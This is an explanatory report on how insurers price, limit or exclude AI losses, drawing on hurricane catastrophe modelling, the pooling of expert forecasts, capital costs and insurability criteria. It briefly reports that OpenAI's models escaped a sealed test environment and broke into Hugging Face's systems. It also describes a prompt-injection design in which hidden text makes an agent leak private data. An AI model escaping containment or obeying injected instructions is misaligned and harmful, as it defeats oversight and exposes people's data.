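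Neither average is right when two experts start from the same prior probability and then find independent evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that the experts' odds should then be multiplied, with a correction for the shared prior. If both groups had learned separate things, the combined figure would be 2.9% from a shared prior of 1%, or 0.03% from a shared prior of 50%. The 2023 participants fit this case badly because they spent eight weeks reading one another's arguments.

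An analyst with enough past forecasts can avoid the argument by using them to estimate how much weight each forecaster deserves. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does this for forecasts made by language models. For AI catastrophes the weights have to come from judgement, so whoever pools the estimates should state the weights. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, which an arithmetic mean matches only if it gives the concerned group a weight of 8% and the sceptics 92%. Those weights might be defensible, but an analyst who reports only the 1.7% leaves them unstated.

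For pricing, the arithmetic mean with stated weights seems the better default, because an insurer's expected loss is proportional to the probability of disaster. The choice of average matters less when both lead to the same decision. A rule that breaks even at a 1% chance of disaster is worth having whether the estimate is 1.7% or 10%, but a rule that breaks even at 5% is worth having only on the arithmetic mean of 10%.

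### How a catastrophe model works

A single probability is enough for a policy that pays a fixed sum. Most insurers need to know how likely losses of every size are, and for natural disasters they get this from a catastrophe model. They usually rent one from a specialist firm, such as Risk Management Solutions (RMS) or its rival AIR Worldwide. A hurricane model has four parts:

- The event catalogue is a list of thousands of simulated storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability.
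- The damage functions give the share of a building's value that a given wind speed destroys, by type of construction.
- The exposure data cover the insured buildings, with their locations, values and materials.
- The policy terms determine how much of the damage the insurer pays, after deductibles and limits.

A small version has three storms and 10,000 houses worth $200,000 each, half on the coast and half inland. Each owner pays the first $4,000 of any damage.

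| Storm | Yearly chance | Damage to each coastal house | Damage to each inland house | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | $10,000 | none | $30 million |
| Strong | 2% | $40,000 | $10,000 | $210 million |
| Extreme | 0.4% | $100,000 | $40,000 | $660 million |

Multiplying each payment by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $9.84 million a year, or $984 per house. The same figures also produce an exceedance probability curve, which shows the yearly probability of losses above each size. If the three storms occur independently, the yearly chance of at least one that costs $30 million or more is about 12%. The chance is 2.4% for $210 million or more and 0.4% for $660 million.

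Insurers often read the curve in the other direction, starting with a probability and finding the loss. The "1-in-100-year loss" is the amount that the insurer has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in a year. Here it is $210 million, because the chance of losing at least that much in a year is above 1%, while the chance of losing more is below 1%. A full model does the same with thousands of storms, usually by simulating many thousands of possible years and counting how many have losses above each amount.

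### Averaging losses or averaging frequencies

Insurers that rent two models have to reconcile two curves, which they call blending. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) describes two methods. Severity blending averages the models' losses at each probability, and frequency blending averages their probabilities for each loss.

Suppose the only possible loss is $10 billion, with a yearly chance of 0.5% in Model A and 2% in Model B. The 1-in-100-year loss is zero in Model A, where the loss comes once in 200 years on average, and $10 billion in Model B, where it comes once in 50. Severity blending averages these two figures to get $5 billion, a loss that is impossible in both models. Frequency blending averages the yearly chances to get 1.25%, which is more than 1%, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $10 billion.

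Frequency blending sometimes gives a less cautious answer than severity blending. At the 1-in-70-year level, a loss counts only if its annual probability is at least 1.43%. The blended probability is 1.25%, so the frequency blend gives a loss of zero, while the severity blend still gives $5 billion. Both methods give the same expected loss of $125 million a year. They differ only in their estimates of losses in bad years, which the insurer needs to set its capital.

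Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending for adding up losses across a company. It keeps the list of individual storms, so an insurer can see which of its contracts the same storm would hit. It also includes doubt about which model is right in the uncertainty. They defend severity blending more modestly, as a way to choose a figure that won't be badly wrong.

They warn that even "a 50–50 blend" is ambiguous, because the average could be arithmetic or geometric. In the example, using the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, which is 1%, instead of the arithmetic mean, 1.25%, lowers the expected loss from $125 million to $100 million. They also note that blending can't make up for bad models, that it helps most when the models rest on different data and theories, and that an insurer with one clearly better model should use it alone.

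An average of several estimates doesn't show how uncertain each modeller is. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2013) compares four firms' estimates of the 1-in-100-year loss for the same set of Florida homes. The estimates ranged from $47.5 billion to $62.1 billion, a difference of less than a third. The firms differed far more in how uncertain they were. AIR's 95% uncertainty interval ran from about $48 billion to $53 billion, while EQECAT's ran from about $18 billion to $103 billion.

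### When hurricane scientists disagreed

After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, RMS had to decide whether past hurricane activity was still a good guide to the future. Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat describe what the company did in *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*. About 180 hurricanes had struck the United States since 1900, enough to estimate a long-run average but too few to reveal a recent change. Atlantic activity had risen since 1995, and scientists disagreed about the cause.

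In October 2005 RMS brought four hurricane scientists together for a workshop in expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting estimates from specialists, led by a neutral facilitator. The scientists discussed the theories and agreed on a shared view, rather than leaving RMS to average their separate numbers. They expected US landfalls over the next five years to exceed the long-run average by about 20% for weaker hurricanes and 35% for major ones.

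The new view raised RMS's loss estimates by 40% in Florida and on the Gulf Coast, as Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) reported. A second panel of seven scientists reached almost the same conclusion that October, according to Claims Journal (2006).

AIR and EQECAT also released models with higher near-term losses in 2006. That agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because models that draw on the same few scientists can share the same mistakes. *A Review of the Performance of Near Term Hurricane Models* (Clark, 2009) reports that Kerry Emanuel and Jim Elsner, who had both sat on RMS's first panel, also reviewed AIR's approach.

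Florida examined RMS's new five-year model more rigorously than most buyers could. In 1995 the state set up a commission to decide which models were acceptable for setting residential rates (Pielke, Dowton and colleagues, *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*). In 2007 the commission's reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen its meteorologists, what it had asked them and why it relied on years with warm seas. They could not confirm that the elicitation was an acceptable technique, and RMS withdrew the model in May (Claims Journal, 2007).

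Consumer groups had called the higher estimates a pretext for raising premiums. RMS replied that most researchers agreed that storm activity had risen, and that the long-run average understated the danger. A month later the commission approved a version that used the plain average since 1900, as its standards required (Hays, *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay*).

The next five years were quiet. A report by the consultancy of Karen Clark, who developed the first hurricane model, compared insured losses with what the models had implied, taking $10 billion a year as the long-run average. Artemis, a news service on reinsurance, gives the totals for 2006 to 2010:

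| | Insured hurricane losses, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|
| EQECAT's near-term model | $68.2 billion |
| RMS's near-term model | $67.2 billion |
| AIR's near-term model | $60.4 billion |
| Long-run average | $50 billion |
| Actual | $15.2 billion |

Clark concluded that five years is too short for a credible estimate. In a statement to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), RMS objected that its model estimated an average rate and did not predict a five-year total.

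RMS had a point, since the long-run average that Florida insisted on was also more than three times too high. AIR Worldwide later counted four hurricane landfalls in those years. At the average rate since 1900, about 1.7 a year, the chance of four or fewer in five years is 7%. At a rate 25% higher, it is 2%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should have ended up about 77% confident in the lower one, which is a real shift but not conclusive. AIR cautions that even ten years can't settle the matter.

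Florida's rule fixed the method before anyone knew what price would result, so neither insurers nor politicians could pick the estimate they liked. But it gave no weight to evidence that activity had risen. An insurer whose reinsurer used the five-year view would have to pay for a danger it couldn't include in its own rates. Weinkle (2013) is more critical of Florida's reliance on models, arguing in *The Prediction Racket* that officials who turned to them to reduce uncertainty ended up describing ever more risk.

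Hurricane modellers came to treat the disagreement as permanent. One presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2013) described many reasonable theories of hurricane activity that fit the data but conflicted with each other. The modeller responded by running nine forecasting models, including the long-run average, and combining them into one rate.

### The 2011 model change

In 2011, two versions of the RMS hurricane model gave conflicting loss estimates. The newer one, version 11, drew on billions of dollars of claims data and estimated higher wind losses inland. Insurers' modelled losses typically rose by 20% to 100%, and some estimates for Texas doubled, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). The industry's 1-in-100-year loss rose by about 50%, and the expected loss on catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if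 a specified disaster happens, doubled on average (Intelligent Insurer, 2011).

The hurricanes had not changed, so an insurer that had fully trusted the old version of the model now had to believe either that it had been charging far too little for years or that the new version was wrong.

Most insurers did neither straight away. Leader's Edge (2011) found that some carriers expected the new version to change their exposure while others didn't, and many were slow to adopt it. RMS's competitors took advantage of the upheaval. AIR's chief executive said that a robust model should not need dramatic updates, a remark that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2012) included in a presentation on the market. Louisiana's insurance commissioner and his actuaries also questioned RMS closely about a 50% rise in average annual losses, according to the minutes of the Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance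 Commission (2011).

When insurers renewed their reinsurance in January 2012, RMS Version 11.0 affected prices less than many had feared. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, said it was not the driving factor people had expected (PropertyCasualty360, *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable*, 2012).

A muted response could be discounting, but sensible pooling would also produce one. If an insurer gave equal weight to three models and one model's estimate rose by 50%, the insurer should have raised its own estimate by about 17%. Guy Carpenter had advised insurers to use several models in this way. It put the plausible range around one model's estimate at 60% to 190% of that estimate for the whole country and 25% to 430% for a small area, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model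 uncertainty* (2011). A 50% rise falls well inside both ranges. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, later used version 11 as the worked example in *Validation of External Cat Models*, which showed its members how to check an outside model before relying on it.

None of these sources shows how individual companies set their prices, so it isn't possible to tell careful insurers from those that ignored the new version because it was inconvenient.

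### How disagreement raises prices through capital

Even an insurer that doesn't mind ambiguity can charge more when models disagree, because it must hold enough capital to survive bad years, and the models disagree most about those years. Dietz and Walker set the premium at the expected loss plus the yearly cost of the extra capital the contract requires. Disagreement can increase that capital, and therefore the premium, while the expected loss stays at the average of the models.

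Suppose an insurer with no other business must keep its yearly chance of ruin at or below 0.5%, and it is considering a contract that pays $100 million after a disaster. If two models both put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.4%, the contract is within the limit, the insurer needs no extra capital, and the price is the expected loss of $400,000. If one model gives 0.1% and the other 0.7%, the average and the expected loss stay the same, but the insurer breaches its limit if the pessimistic model is right. To meet the limit under the worst credible model, it must hold about $100 million in capital. At a 10% cost of capital, that adds $10 million a year and raises the price to $10.4 million.

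That contract exaggerates the effect because it pays everything or nothing and the insurer has no other customers. Economists have applied Dietz and Walker's rule to a more realistic case, wind damage to about five million Florida homes. They used 15 models of hurricane activity and kept the same 0.5% limit and 10% cost of capital. The average expected loss was $3.8 billion a year.

| How the insurer uses the 15 models | Yearly premium |
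|---|---|
| Relies on the model with the lowest premium alone | $8.8 billion |
| Average expected loss, with capital weighted equally between the best and worst cases | $11.3 billion |
| Average expected loss, with capital for the worst case | $13.6 billion |
| Relies on the most pessimistic model alone | $16.3 billion |

Capital accounted for most of the price in every row. Moving from equal weights to the worst case raised the premium by 20%. For 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica, where the uncertainty was about how well the buildings would withstand wind, the same change raised it by 43%. These increases are close to the surcharges of a quarter to a half that insurers added in the pricing experiments, so a surcharge alone doesn't show how an insurer views ambiguity.

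Blending gave lower prices than the equally weighted rule. In the Florida case, frequency blending produced a premium below that of 12 of the 15 individual models. An insurer using that blend would have had to add about 15% to reach $11.3 billion. Adding 25%, as some actuaries do as a rule of thumb, would have raised the premium to about $12.3 billion, still below the worst-case price. A margin that looks excessive may therefore only make up for a blended price that is too low.

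The capital explanation is incomplete. In the 1992 warranty experiment, when experts disagreed about a 1% chance that a shared flaw would break all 100,000 computers, the median actuary wanted $11.11 per computer. That is close to the $11 needed to cover the expected loss of $1 and a 10% return on the whole $10 million payout. When the experts agreed on 1%, the median actuary charged only $1.22. Under a 0.5% limit, the insurer needs the full $10 million in both cases, because 1% exceeds that limit. The capital requirement therefore doesn't explain the price difference, so the actuaries were either using some other limit or reacting to the disagreement itself.

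How much weight to give the worst case is also a choice. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, observes that the usual pricing methods leave out ambiguity about the models. An insurer that includes it must decide how cautious to be, though rating agencies, which grade insurers' financial strength, can force that decision. Guy Carpenter noted that after the 2011 change, reinsurers had to show in their rating meetings how version 11 affected their own figures. Even a reinsurer that doubted the new model had to hold capital as though it might be right.

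The price also depends heavily on which models count as credible. Adding one extreme model raises the price even if hardly anyone believes it, and in the Florida case a single outlier accounted for much of the worst-case premium. An AI insurer that admitted every published estimate would have to include Roman Yampolskiy's 99% estimate, which no premium could cover.

### Why AI is harder to model

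No one has a mature catastrophe model for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists building one among the insurance industry's unfinished tasks. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the other contributors include staff of insurers, the broker Aon, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of them would gain from a larger market for AI insurance, though they openly acknowledge that such a market is far off. A part-by-part comparison with a hurricane model shows what an AI catastrophe model still lacks.

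The event catalogue is the biggest gap. Hurricane modellers had 180 landfalls to learn from and still disagreed. The closest thing for AI is a classification by CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort possible AI losses into six families:

- legal claims over how developers built a model, such as copyright suits
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on
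- bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself
- physical harm, from robots to biological agents
- attacks that use AI or exploit it
- failures in the supply chain that many companies share

The list includes real cases for most families, such as a US jury's award of $243 million in 2025 over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. But it has no probabilities or loss estimates for future events, so an insurer can use it to check what its policies cover and not to draw an exceedance curve.

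Insurers also lack damage functions for AI. Wind at a given speed does similar damage to similar roofs, whereas the harm from a faulty AI model depends on what each customer let it do. Exposure data are poor too. An insurer knows where the houses it covers are, but it may not know how its customers use AI. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but not what for. Questionnaires go out of date quickly. Policy terms add uncertainty because many existing policies neither name nor exclude AI losses, and insurers will read the same wording differently.

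People who misuse AI also adapt, unlike hurricanes. An attacker who finds one method blocked tries another, and each new model changes what attackers can attempt. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. That would be an eightfold increase over a one-year policy, so claims from the first month may be of little use in predicting claims in the last. RMS's scientists, by contrast, were forecasting a rate they expected to last 10 to 15 years.

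Shared models are the problem insurers can best quantify. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments of the large models on which other AI products run. If an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 AI claim, about $1.9 million covers all but the worst year in 200. If instead 270 customers rely on each of three providers, and each provider has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that hits all its customers at once, the expected loss stays at $1 million a year, but the 1-in-200-year loss rises to about $27 million. At a 10% cost of capital, the extra capital needed adds about $2,500 to each customer's price, on top of an expected loss of $1,000.

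Disagreement makes this worse, because advisers who differ on the probability can also differ on whether the insurer needs the capital at all. If one adviser puts each provider's chance of failure at 0.1%, the chance that any of the three fails is 0.3%, and an insurer with a 0.5% limit need not hold capital for such failures. If another adviser says 2%, the chance is 5.9% and the insurer needs the $27 million.

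Professional modellers have not always thought such a failure serious enough to model. In 2025, Guy Carpenter asked two cyber modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence, whether AI was yet a "single point of failure", a shared technology whose breakdown would disrupt many companies at the same time. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that both said no because too few companies depended on AI heavily enough. They expected it to make existing cyberattacks more frequent and severe. By 2026, CyberCube was describing thousands of organisations as dependent on a handful of AI models, and had made the failure of those models one of its six families.

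Hurricane models include nothing like a government order that takes the same tool away from every customer on the same day. This happened in June 2026, when the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its release. The model returned on 1 July.

The most quoted loss figure comes from a scenario rather than a model. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after 11 September 2001. They present this as a worst case and attach no probability to it. The expert panel's 3.9% a year can't serve as that probability, because it also covers much smaller events.

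Of the methods used for hurricanes, expert elicitation transfers most easily to AI, but the objections to it transfer too. Florida's reviewers asked who had picked the panel and what it had been asked. The 2023 AI project chose its participants because they disagreed, and at least one superforecaster misread the expert panel's question about rapid progress. An insurer could still pool such forecasts by a stated rule for losses of a few billion dollars, where the forecasts are close together. For a failure at a shared provider, it would learn more by counting how many of its customers use each provider. That count shows the most it could lose at once, without anyone having to agree on a probability.

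## Pricing, limiting or excluding AI losses

After counting how many customers depend on the same AI provider, an underwriter still has to decide what to offer each of them. The policy can leave AI unmentioned, explicitly cover AI losses up to a limit, or exclude them. The underwriter can also decline to insure the customer. Insurers had tried all four approaches by December 2026.

Most AI claims so far have been fairly ordinary. A chatbot gives a customer wrong information, a text generator accuses a real person of an invented crime, or a hiring program rejects applicants because of their age. Insurers have long paid for the same mistakes when people make them. They use "catastrophe" to mean a single event that brings claims from thousands of policyholders, such as a fault in a widely used model. Both kinds of loss are far less severe than the collapse of civilisation that the estimates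 of 20% and 0.12% refer to.

### Leaving AI unmentioned

Insurers wrote most of their standard business policies before generative AI came into wide use. Most people in the industry agree that these policies cover AI losses, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. This is called silent cover because the wording neither names AI nor excludes it.

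Whether an insurer would pay is less certain. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI dangers with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. It finds silent cover mostly where AI is the tool behind a loss but not its legal cause. If criminals use a faked video of an executive to trick a company into transferring money, the company might claim on its crime policy or its cyber policy, and each insurer might say the other should pay.

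How a cyber insurance policy defines "user" can determine whether it covers what a rogue AI agent does. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check the definition in their policies, because the insurer may not have to pay if "user" means an employee or a contractor.

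Silent cover exposes an insurer to claims for which it has collected no premium. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in unpriced silent cover.

When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may be unsure whether it covers AI losses, as well as how likely those losses are. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 AI claim, and its lawyers think there is an even chance that the policy covers such claims. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. But every customer has the same wording, so one court ruling would probably decide coverage for nearly all of them, and the insurer would then owe either about $1 million a year or nothing. The shared wording makes the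 losses correlated even if the AI faults are independent.

### What silent cyber cover taught insurers

Insurers have overlooked the risks of a new technology before. Property policies from the early years of the internet often neither explicitly covered nor excluded damage by malicious software, and insurers did not charge for it. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world and disabled computers at many large companies. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck.

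Lloyd's responded by ordering its members to state whether they covered cyber losses. According to Leung and colleagues, underwriters of property reinsurance had to include or exclude these losses explicitly by 2020. Each insurer could choose either, but could no longer leave cyber coverage unstated, an option nobody had priced.

Insurers began selling separate cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and low limits. According to CSIS, standard liability policies then gained cyber exclusions during the 2000s and 2010s, while specialists sold cover for the excluded losses. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017, at companies such as Target and Equifax, gave insurers the claims data they needed. By the end of the 2010s, roughly 20 years after the first policies, cyber insurance was an ordinary product.

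Insurers seem to have learned from silent cyber cover, because they began writing AI exclusions before suffering an AI loss on the scale of NotPetya. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, checked their customers' security only superficially, and may have helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Excluding a risk and then selling specialist cover for it can therefore create a profitable market without making anyone much safer.

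Cyber insurers have already faced losses that hit many companies at once. NotPetya spread from company to company, and CSIS itself cites the 2024 outage that followed a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike as an example of a shared failure. CSIS still thinks AI will be harder to insure than cyber, partly because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software. That reason understates the correlated losses in cyber insurance. The cyber market grew despite them, although insurers sold the cover with low limits for many years.

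### Excluding AI

The standard exclusions for generative AI have been in force since January 2026. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, publishes policy wording that many US insurers use. Its AI forms are optional additions to a business's general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures other people or damages their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

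| Form | What it removes, if generative AI gave rise to the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for a business's products and finished work |

"Personal and advertising injury" means harms such as libel and invasion of privacy. An insurer that adds only CG 40 48 doesn't cover libel by a customer's chatbot, but still covers a death that results from the chatbot's advice. CG 40 47 excludes both. The forms apply only to generative AI, so an insurer that uses them may still have to pay when an older kind of program steers a warehouse robot into a worker.

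Some insurers have gone much further. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. CSIS points out that this wording would let the insurer refuse to pay as soon as somebody alleged that AI was involved, however weak the allegation.

More than 60 US property and casualty insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April, the technology news outlet The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

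These figures are for permissions to use an exclusion, and the filings don't show how many policies now include one. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time" but that it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers will probably start using the exclusions soon. Regulatory approval also doesn't show that an exclusion is wise, because state regulators review solvency and consumer protection and generally don't tell insurers which risks to accept.

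In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, published a grid that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of business insurance. It marks 13 of the 112 combinations as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded, which gives the much-quoted figure of about 80%. The grid shows how patchy AI cover is, but very little about how much cover insurers have withdrawn, although CSIS presents it as a picture of their retreat. It came out before the standard exclusions took effect, and some of its gaps must exist because different policies cover different risks. An employment policy, for example, doesn't cover patent infringement.

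### Covering AI by name, up to a limit

A small group of insurers sells affirmative cover, which names AI losses and states the terms. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system exceeds that rate. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers invented or inaccurate output, poor performance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Testudo, which began selling policies in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI. In June the insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its existing products.

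A policy limit makes it matter much less whose probability is right. Suppose one adviser thinks a customer has a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1.5 billion AI loss and another thinks 2%. Without a limit, the insurer's expected yearly loss is $7.5 million on the first estimate and $30 million on the second. With a $25 million limit, it is $125,000 or $500,000. The advisers still disagree by a factor of four, but the difference in expected loss has shrunk from $22.5 million to $375,000, which an insurer could cover by adding a margin to the premium.

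A limit on each policy doesn't cap the insurer's total losses. If one fault in a shared model could produce a maximum claim from every customer that uses it, an insurer willing to lose $100 million in one event can sell only four $25 million policies to users of that model. It could sell more by lowering the limits, or by capping its combined payout for any one event and leaving customers to bear the losses above the cap.

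Insurers also control their exposure by choosing whom to cover. In October 2024, AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policies for losses such as the corruption of training data and violations of the European Union's AI Act. The cover is available to companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not to companies that use services such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can examine the data and testing behind a company's own model, but a company that rents a model usually can't see inside it any better than its insurer can.

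The list of products probably overstates how much cover the market offers. Leung and colleagues count a danger as covered if an insurer names it in its public material, and they warn that a stricter test based on the contracts would show much less cover.

Customers seem to want the cover. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six large markets. More than 90% said they needed protection against AI losses, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But the respondents didn't have to commit any money, and a 10% increase would cover little of the insurer's costs if it had to hold a lot of extra capital.

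### Insuring the companies that build AI

Insurers rarely announce when they turn customers away, so the best evidence on refusals comes from AI developers, who can't buy nearly as much cover as they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though one person who knew the policy told the newspaper the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

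Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover model developers. He said they could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but not a developer's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims from the businesses using its model.

CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered captives, insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive helps a developer set money aside, but the developer still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance from another insurer.

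Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), it warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Anthropic also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement and that it had promised some customers compensation with no upper limit, according to Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

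Commentators disagreed about how seriously to take the warning. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted more than 90 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and called them some of the most extreme in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and was playing the danger down to sound normal. Both may be partly right. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, since investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. The warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, and it contains no figure that an underwriter could use to set a premium. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what its policies cover and what its insurers declined to sell it.

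### Whether severe AI harm is insurable

Insurers have a standard checklist of nine criteria for deciding whether private companies can cover a risk. The Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set it out in 1982 in *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. In 2025 the Geneva Association applied the criteria to generative AI and found that generative AI violated three, strained five and met one. CSIS lists the three violated criteria as maximum possible loss, information asymmetry and average loss, but elsewhere in the same report it lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

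That assessment mixes chatbot errors with disasters. The table separates them and defines severe harm as something like the $100 billion event in the expert panel's question. Its verdicts are judgements based on market evidence, not the Geneva Association's conclusions.

| Berliner's criterion | Everyday AI claims | Severe AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Mostly | Partly |
| The largest possible loss is bearable | Yes, with a limit | No |
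| The average loss is predictable | Not yet | No |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate a rate | Increasingly | No |
| The insurer knows about as much as the customer | No | No |
| The premium suits both sides | Probably | Only for low limits |
| The limits are acceptable | For many businesses | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Mostly | Disputed |
| The law allows cover | Mostly | Mostly, but not for every fine |

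Some AI failures are closer to certainties, so they may not meet insurers' requirement that losses happen by chance. Leung and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. An attacker who hides instructions in that text can reliably make the agent hand over the data. Customers should fix such a design before asking anyone to insure it. There is a similar doubt about severe harm if a developer releases a model that its own tests have shown to be dangerous, because the resulting loss would be less of an accident.

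AI risk most clearly fails Berliner's test of the largest possible loss. A $100 billion event would cost 2,000 times the highest limit the specialist insurers offer. Berliner's list has no separate test for whether losses are independent, but Leung and colleagues add one to their version. They regard dependence on a few shared models as the only new obstacle AI presents, since the other difficulties have precedents in older kinds of insurance.

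For the average loss, CSIS cites awards, claims and settlements ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It wrongly attributes them all to systems confidently generating false content. The Anthropic case was about copyright, and the engineering firm Arup, another of its examples, lost $25 million to criminals who used a faked video. Insurers would find these losses much easier to price if they sorted them into separate kinds of claim, just as they price shoplifting separately from warehouse fires. They can't yet do this for severe harm, because there are no cases to sort.

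Lawsuits over generative AI are now common enough for insurers to begin estimating their frequency. For severe harm, an insurer would have to rely on a forecast rate, such as the expert panel's 3.9% a year, which also covers much smaller events.

Insurers know less than their customers about how those customers use AI, and restricted access to models widens the gap. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that underwriters could not evaluate the most advanced systems, because developers limit access to them and public tests have become too easy. It wrote that this left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Customers also have less reason to be careful once they are insured.

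An insurer can sell a $25 million policy at a price many businesses would accept, but for larger policies the cost of capital makes up most of the price. In the earlier example of an all-or-nothing $100 million contract on which two models disagreed, the price was 26 times the expected loss. A developer facing claims in the billions could probably buy reasonably priced cover only for a sum too small to help it much.

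Insurance can reward bad behaviour, as reimbursing ransoms may have done, and covering a developer for the consequences of its own recklessness would raise the same public policy objection. The law is a smaller obstacle, though some countries don't let companies insure against regulatory fines, which can reach 7% of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act.

A risk that fails some of the criteria can still become insurable. Private insurers were also unwilling to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism until governments agreed to bear the largest losses.

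### Does disagreement over catastrophe explain the retreat?

Since professional insurers charge more when experts disagree, it would be natural to suppose that the quarrel over AI catastrophe has scared them off. The reasons that insurers and brokers have given point elsewhere:

| Who | Reason given |
|---|---|
| AIG | Claims from a wide-ranging technology will probably increase |
| Lockton Re | Liability insurers have neither modelled nor priced AI |
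| Lloyd's Market Association, from a survey of 144 market participants | Insurers collect little data on how customers use AI |
| Gallagher Re | Underwriters can't evaluate the most advanced models |
| Aon's Kalinich | One developer's mistake could cause thousands of claims |

None of these reasons involves the experts' estimates of catastrophe. The closest an insurer seems to have come to citing them was in October 2026, when the head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). That comment was about one company's prospectus and came months after dozens of insurers had filed their exclusions.

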